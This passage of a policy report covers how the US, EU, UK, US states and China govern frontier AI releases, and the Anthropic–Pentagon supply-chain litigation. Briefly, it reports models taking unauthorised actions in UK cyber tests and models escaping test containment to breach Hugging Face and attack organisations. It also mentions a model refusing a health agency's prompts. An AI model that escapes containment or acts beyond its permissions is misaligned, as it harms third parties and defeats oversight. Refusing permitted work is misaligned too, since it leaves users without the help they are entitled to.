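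A customer left off a partner list has little recourse under the order, which creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

Several security bodies share the work.

| Body | What it is | What it does before a release |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | The Pentagon's signals-intelligence agency | Its director determines the threshold for covered models. It also helps to design the benchmark and the framework. |
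| CAISI | Commerce's AI testing centre | Tests models and their safeguards under agreements with developers. The order does not name it, but requires consultation with Commerce through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body. |
| CISA | The Homeland Security agency that protects civilian government networks | Helps to design the benchmark and framework, and advises the NSA. It also helps agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals to obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. |
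| National Cyber Director | The president's adviser on cybersecurity policy | Advises the NSA and the agencies designing the framework. The director's office was one of two that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. |

The Treasury shares responsibility for the framework with the NSA and CISA, while Commerce, the only department known to have taken a frontier model off the market, has just a consulting role. The order doesn't let any of these bodies block a release.

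### GPT-5.6 and its 20 customers

OpenAI was the first developer to experience the voluntary approach in practice, when the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science and technology office asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. It also reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

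On June 26, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to roughly 20 customers it did not name. According to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, OpenAI complied but objected publicly, saying it did not want the government to control access this way in the long run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited preview "bad news" on X and said the company had planned an open launch.

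It is not entirely clear how much control officials had over the 20 names. O'Brien reported that only customers approved by the administration could use the model. OpenAI said more cautiously in its announcement that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Sharing a list commits a company to less than submitting it for approval, but the difference may matter little if the government can object to a name and the company wants to launch.

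Officials also had no finished standard to apply, and the order's 60 days had not run out. OpenAI had rated the model below "Critical", the highest cyber level in its own risk framework. Fortune (2026) reported that in tests on Firefox and Chrome, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. Axios' source said the government had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The government acted despite OpenAI's rating and, as far as outsiders can tell, did not base its decision on an NSA benchmark.

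On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and general release followed. The restriction lasted about two weeks, roughly as long as Altman had told employees to expect.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had a real choice, because it complied and nobody learned what officials would have done if it had refused. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the review is voluntary in name only, because every developer had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a group more sympathetic to the administration's politics, similarly concluded that the order had created an involuntary approval system in practice. There is some evidence that OpenAI acted by choice. It had been working with officials on the release since before Fable 5 went offline,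 and it had its own reasons for caution, including two more weeks of planned human testing. But Altman's complaint makes it hard to believe that OpenAI would have limited the launch this tightly if nobody had asked.

### Who approves the partners now?

In July CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, now needed government approval. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed this.

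According to Quartz (2026), CNBC also described a new government programme, "Gold Eagle", which would have central authority to decide which partners get new models. Quartz calls it a clearinghouse, so it may be the cybersecurity clearinghouse that the June order required the Treasury to form. If so, its role has grown since the order, under which it was to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches but had no part in choosing customers.

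The White House's position and CNBC's account are partly compatible, because a developer may be free to stay out of the process but have to accept the government's decisions about its partners if it takes part. Lutnick's remark that his department had worked to "approve" Fable 5 fits the White House's description less well, although he was talking about the end of an export-control dispute, not an ordinary review.

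### A framework that only some companies have read

The administration finished its framework by the August deadline but would not disclose what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified, but not the framework. A White House official defended the secrecy in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

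The next day officials went through the framework with a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Much of what is known about it comes from Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, who drew on people familiar with the process and on other reports. By these accounts:

- The framework covers closed models that show state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk, but defines neither of those two terms clearly.
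- Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch rather than at an early stage of training.
- A mixture of administration officials carries out the review, rather than a single agency.
- The model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees have limited access to it.

Nolan thinks the limit on employees may apply to the developer's own staff. If it does, a review could slow down research as well as sales, because developers use their unreleased models for their own work. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November, so a full 30-day review would also take up a large part of the time before the next version. A developer could lose less time by doing its own final tests during the review.

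Even companies that attended the briefing left without knowing how long reviews would take, who would have access to their models or what the government hoped to learn, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. This makes some practical sense, because a developer can't stage access to a model once anyone can download its weights. But it also means that the review misses the strong Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington. American open-weight developers could gain from having fewer obstacles, or they could lose customers who prefer a model the government has reviewed. Some of them told Nolan that they were unsure whether they could submit a model for review. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left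 and right called in September for the framework to be published, and notes that the preview had largely left out open-source developers.

Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject its Democratic counterpart. There are good reasons to keep the exact cyber threshold from attackers, but they apply much less to the rules for choosing partners. A hospital or small bank that wants early access has no published criteria to meet, and may never learn that it was considered and rejected.

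The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Releases since September

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September, went through the government's review. Altman confirmed this in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), calling the review productive and voluntary and adding, "But we of course did it." The review's length and findings are not public.

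OpenAI had also chosen to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), which rates Astra as the company's first model at the Critical cyber level. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. When OpenAI released Astra, a limited set of organisations got it first, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Only a small group of testers got access to its most advanced cyber abilities, with a wider group of defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

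Ordinary customers thus had a shorter wait after Astra's launch than after GPT-5.6's, although OpenAI rates Astra as the more dangerous model. This is most likely because the government finished its review before the launch this time. OpenAI could also open the model to most customers while withholding the abilities that concerned officials most. Anthropic similarly sells Fable to the public and reserves Mythos for vetted organisations.

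There appears to be no public account of whether the government reviewed either of the November releases, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, or how long any review lasted. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, includes OpenAI's own assessment of the model's cyber capabilities. Anthropic promised in June to give officials early access, so a review of Fable 5.2 is likely.

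### What the UK's testers can ask for

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, can ask developers for frontier models before launch, test those it receives and publish its findings. It has no legal power to demand access or delay a release, so it depends on developers' cooperation.

AISI tested Mythos Preview in April and found it more capable at cyber tasks than any other model it had evaluated, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. Anthropic had previously given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and used their findings to improve its safeguards. But Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to Ticong (2026), *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, which cites the Financial Times. The FT called this the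 first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch.

Anthropic has not explained the decision. Trusted access to Mythos 5.1 was limited to selected US organisations, but this cannot fully explain it, because AISI had tested Mythos 5 despite similar limits. The August framework may have changed what Anthropic could share. Or the company may have been reacting to AISI's recent cyber tests, in which models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards, and it found no real-world harm. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations afterwards.

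Whatever the reason, AISI missed the test before launch, so it can no longer find problems in time for Anthropic to fix them before customers use the model. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warned in July that shutting out foreign safety institutes would weaken the evidence about these models. The Cabinet Office told the FT only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with developers, including Anthropic. AISI has little bargaining power because only Anthropic can give it access to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic can have CAISI test its models instead.

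## What do existing laws require, and of whom?

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of the laws that now govern the sale of frontier models. It lets the European Commission demand access to models, which Britain's AISI can only request. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in advance that from August 2026 requests for information and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory", according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. California has a narrower law in force, New York has one that starts in January 2027, and China reviews AI services before the public can use them. Most duties fall on developers. Cloud platforms have few, and customers have heavy ones mainly when they use AI for something sensitive, such as lending.

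### What the EU asks of a model's developer

The AI Act treats models separately from "AI systems", its term for the products that companies build on them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must comply wherever it is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Selling access through a cloud platform counts as putting the model on the EU market, just as a direct sale does.

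Every developer of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used in training;
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

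If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones and poses a "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. Today's frontier models almost certainly exceed this threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than the Act presumes, but the model keeps the label unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also apply the label to a model below the threshold.

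The developer of a model labelled as having systemic risk has four more duties. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. It doesn't have to wait for the Commission's approval before it starts selling. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the basic duties if their licence is free enough, unless the model has systemic risk.

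### Building on someone else's model

Most business customers adapt a model or write software around it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing used in the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, far more than a bank would use to adjust a model to its own documents. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes. The guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which could interpret the Act differently.

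A company that builds a product on a model takes on the duties for the product, while the developer keeps those for the model. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the company takes over the model duties too if it brings the model into the EU after the developer has explicitly excluded that market.

These product duties are heaviest for uses the Act classes as high-risk, including hiring, education and credit. They were due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready. The Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, did not delay the duties on model developers or the Commission's powers over those developers.

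### A US model, a Frankfurt data centre and a German bank

Suppose a US developer trains a frontier model and a US cloud platform runs it in Frankfurt. A German bank uses the model to build a tool that screens loan applicants. The developer would have the same duties under the AI Act if the data centre were in Virginia. The location matters more under data-protection law, which restricts sending personal data out of the EU.

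The amended AI Act, as published on EUR-Lex, requires the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its model, tools and services to sign a written agreement specifying what information, technical access and help the suppliers will give. This rule covers the model's developer and probably also a cloud platform that hosts the model, though the Act has no special category for such platforms. The Omnibus also made breaches punishable by fines, which should help the bank in negotiations. If the bank buys through a cloud catalogue, most of its dealings may be with the cloud, so it will have to make sure the developer is also bound by the agreement.

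The bank both makes the tool and uses it, so it has two sets of duties. As the maker, it must control the tool's risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. As the user, or "deployer", it must assess the effect on applicants' fundamental rights before it first uses the tool. The commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* lists evaluating creditworthiness among the uses that need this assessment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is still drafting the template banks will have to use, and is taking comments until January 15, 2027.

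The table shows who owes what to whom. It includes the main duties under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, which already apply.

| Who owes it | What it owes | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Documentation on request, notice of systemic risk, incident reports | AI Office | Now |
| Developer | Information about the model's abilities and limits | Bank | Now |
| Developer and, probably, cloud | Technical access and help, under a written agreement | Bank | December 2, 2027 |
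| Cloud | Secure processing of applicants' data, on the bank's instructions | Bank | Now (GDPR) |
| Bank | Information about the use of their data, and safeguards against purely automated decisions | Applicants | Now (GDPR) |
| Bank | Risk controls, records and human oversight | National supervisor | December 2, 2027 |
| Bank | Results of the fundamental rights assessment | National supervisor | December 2, 2027 |

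The AI Office supervises the developer, while the national financial supervisor, BaFin in Germany, would normally supervise the bank's screening tool. If the developer had built the tool itself and sold it to the bank, the AI Office would supervise the developer for both the model and the tool. BaFin would still oversee the bank's use of the tool.

The bank could avoid the high-risk duties for a while by starting before December 2, 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the rules will cover systems already on the market before that date only if someone substantially modifies them afterward. But developers regularly retire old models. Switching the tool to a new model might count as a substantial modification, so a developer's decision to retire the old one could end the bank's exemption.

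If a customer turns a finished general-purpose product, such as a chatbot, into a high-risk system, the original developer must normally share its documentation and known failures with the customer and give access for testing. The developer has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. A bank that wants to screen loans with an ordinary chatbot may therefore not be entitled to this help, depending on the developer's terms.

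### Fines, restrictions and recalls

The Commission's powers over model developers began on August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's annual turnover reached $65 billion, the annual rate reported in July, its maximum fine would be about $1.95 billion. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing a request for information, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

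The most drastic power is in *Article 93* of the Act, under which the European Commission may request a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where necessary and appropriate. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The dispute over Fable 5 in the United States ended in a similar way, but the EU has written the procedure into law.

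Withdrawing a model that runs on a company's servers would mean cutting off EU customers. A withdrawal would have much less effect on an open-weight model, since existing copies would stay in use.

The AI Office's small staff may limit how often the Commission uses these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National authorities, which will enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems, were behind schedule. By March 2026, only eight member states had given the Commission a point of contact (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

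### The first enforcement cases

In March, before the AI Office could compel large developers to cooperate, an official said they had been hesitant to share information, even through the training summary that the Act requires, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*. On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reported that they went to more than 30 companies. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

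The most serious cases concern two incidents from the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

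On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He also raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more details, including the number of incidents and where they had affected the EU.

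According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Neither incident appears to have led to a fine or withdrawal.

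It is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the question. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers testing. The Commission's best reply is probably that developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks from development as well as from sale and use, so a failure to contain a model during tests could be evidence of a poor risk assessment. This reading seems reasonable where the developer already sells the model in the EU, but it is harder to apply to a model that the developer has never released.

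The Commission has moved much more slowly than the US Commerce Department did with Fable 5. The EU procedure gives developers more warning and a chance to respond, but it could also leave a dangerous model on sale for months while officials correspond with its developer.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law.

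| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Developers above the same two thresholds |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish reports on new models, file a statement with a new state office |
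| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Starts January 1, 2027 |

Both thresholds are ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. Neither law imposes duties on a cloud platform for hosting another company's model or on a customer for using one.

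Neither state can use these laws to keep a model off the market. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that provision. The fines are also small relative to the largest developers' revenue. At its July revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

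SB 53 may influence developers mainly by making their own promises enforceable. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published framework required. OpenAI disputed this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. A developer can reduce this legal risk by following its framework more carefully, but also by promising less in the next one.

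The federal government has tried to override state AI laws, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act have so far survived. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband funding. Only Congress or a court can override a state law, however, so developers still have to comply with SB 53 and prepare for the RAISE Act.

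### China's review before launch

Unlike the EU and the two US states, China requires a government review before the public can use a model. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must pass two steps before it opens a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots.

1. The company assesses the service's security, covering its training data, its safeguards and the answers it gives. A 2024 technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions across 31 types of risk. These include political content, such as challenges to the socialist system, as well as discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a separate list that it should not answer.
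2. The company files the results and other documents with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Provincial and national officials review the filing and can test the model themselves.

Officials call this a filing, but it works much like a licence because the service can't legally open until they accept the filing. A company building an app on a model that has already been through this process completes a simpler registration.

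These rules make it very hard for a foreign developer to sell to the Chinese public. The same 2024 standard requires companies that build services on somebody else's model to use one the regulator has accepted. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can ask other agencies to block it. A foreign company that wants to offer AI features in China therefore usually needs a Chinese model. Apple, for example, chose Alibaba as a partner for its iPhones there.

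The Measures do not cover a company that uses AI internally without offering it to the public in China. A factory in Shanghai could in principle use an American model for its own work. But it would still have to follow China's rules on sending data abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell to customers in China.

### Launches that law delayed or changed

The best-documented delays in Europe came from privacy and competition law, mostly before the AI Act's duties on models began. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about a month later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. The authority welcomed the changes but continued its investigation.

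Google postponed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023, saying it wanted to expand responsibly after talking to experts and regulators. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google in the EU, said it had not received a detailed briefing or an impact assessment. Google launched Bard in the EU a month later, after giving users more information and control, and agreed to report back to the regulator.

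In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU "due to the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta was objecting to data-protection law, not the AI Act. The Irish regulator had asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts, and Meta had decided to pause. Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 then barred EU companies from using the multimodal models directly, though Europeans could still use other companies' products that contained them.

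Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU in 2024 because of the Digital Markets Act, which requires large platforms to open parts of their products to competitors. Apple said that opening its products in this way could compromise users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, replied that the decision was a "stunning" admission that the features would restrict competition. Apple brought the features to iPhones in the EU on March 31, 2025.

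In three of these four cases the product arrived within a year, and in the Italian and Bard cases the regulator got changes in return. A regulator can set conditions for selling a model in the EU but, as Meta's case shows, can't make a developer offer it there. The effect of the AI Act itself is harder to measure, since a developer can leave Europe out of a launch without giving a reason. When journalists asked in September 2026 which versions of the models were available in the EU, the Commission declined to comment.

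## How much power does the US government have as a customer?

The US government both buys and regulates frontier models, and as a buyer it can ask for terms that no law requires a developer to accept. A developer can usually turn down the sale and keep its other customers. When Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to cut it off from many of its other customers. A court in San Francisco has since struck down most of his measures, but an appeals court in Washington has upheld Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

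### The $200 million contract

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the relationship broke down, drawing on the two sides' emails and sworn statements.

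Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were already looser than its terms for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human making the decision. These prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. The Pentagon had not treated them as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

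In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even one the developer's policy prohibits. On January 9 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include this clause. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

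The clause matters because some of what Anthropic objected to is legal. For example, the military can legally buy and analyse commercial data about Americans, including their locations. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for them.

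The Pentagon mainly argued that elected officials and their appointees should decide how the military fights. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at a think tank that backed the government in court, made the same argument in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He said a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

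Two incidents gave this argument some support. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a meeting in December Anthropic's leaders expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. That would work poorly in the middle of an operation. A senior official also said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, an Anthropic executive asked the software firm Palantir whether the forces had used Claude. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

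On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5pm on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation for suppliers whose products are found to endanger national security systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second implies that national security depends on it.

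Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47pm the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He formalized the designation on March 3. The next morning Michael, who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in his memo, sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

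### One label under two laws

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A provision Congress passed because it feared attacks on Pentagon systems through their suppliers | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, on the appeals court's reading |
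| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | Blocked the designation on March 26 | Refused to suspend the exclusion on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Found the designation unlawful on August 27 | Upheld the exclusion 2–1 on September 25 |

Challenges under § 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, and a company must file within 60 days of receiving notice (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). The San Francisco case also covered the President's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

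### Why the San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic

Lin concluded that § 3252 concerns covert acts, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in a product. Anthropic, by contrast, had openly insisted on two contract terms, and she found no reason to think it would turn to sabotage if it didn't get them.

The Pentagon's explanation of the danger also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. But the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

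The Pentagon also failed to follow required procedures. The law requires the Secretary to consider less intrusive measures and to explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth did not discuss such measures in his six letters to congressional committees. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating the contract, and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

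Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. This is a fair point, since the refusal and the publicity came at almost the same time. But once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove this, and Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" while announcing the punishment. Lin also found no mention of a supply-chain concern in the record until the dispute had reached the newspapers.

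Anthropic did not win on everything. Lin rejected its separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps to drop Claude. She also left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was likely to appeal.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

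The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government from the start. In April, it refused to suspend the exclusion. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. US forces were fighting in Iran at the time and using Claude there.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out their reasoning. They held that § 4713 covers the risk that anyone may manipulate a product's design or operation to deny its function, whatever their motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a kill switch didn't help Anthropic, because the company shapes each new version through training and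 the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Katsas also took seriously Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

This fear has some basis, since a model's training can make it refuse a request even if nobody interferes with it. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin treated the incident as an ordinary mismatch between a product and its user, which Anthropic worked with the agency to fix. But a military commander might not have time to wait for a fix.

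The majority also rejected Anthropic's other objections. It accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude. It held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic later received the evidence, responded to it and lost its request for reconsideration on June 3. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

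Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, because the statute lists it alongside verbs such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

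Every developer shapes its models through training, so if training counts as manipulation and motives are irrelevant, the majority's reading of the law could cover any developer that disagrees with the Pentagon about a contract term. The majority could reply that a developer willing to allow every lawful use is less likely to withhold a function. But the government argued in San Francisco that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever its contract said, and if that was the real worry, signing the clause would not have removed it.

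The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition in § 3252. They are much harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin focused mainly on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations, while the passage Bot Mutiny quotes from the majority is about Anthropic's support for regulation. This may explain part of the difference, but the judges also seem to have drawn opposite conclusions about why Hegseth acted.

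On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) describes a rehearing as likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

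### What a defence contractor may do with Claude

Lin's ruling removed Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling left the § 4713 exclusion in force. As of early December 2026, whether a contractor may use Claude therefore depends on the purpose.

| Use of Claude | Position |
|---|---|
| Selling it to the Pentagon, alone or inside another product | Not allowed |
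| Using it to carry out a Pentagon contract | Not allowed |
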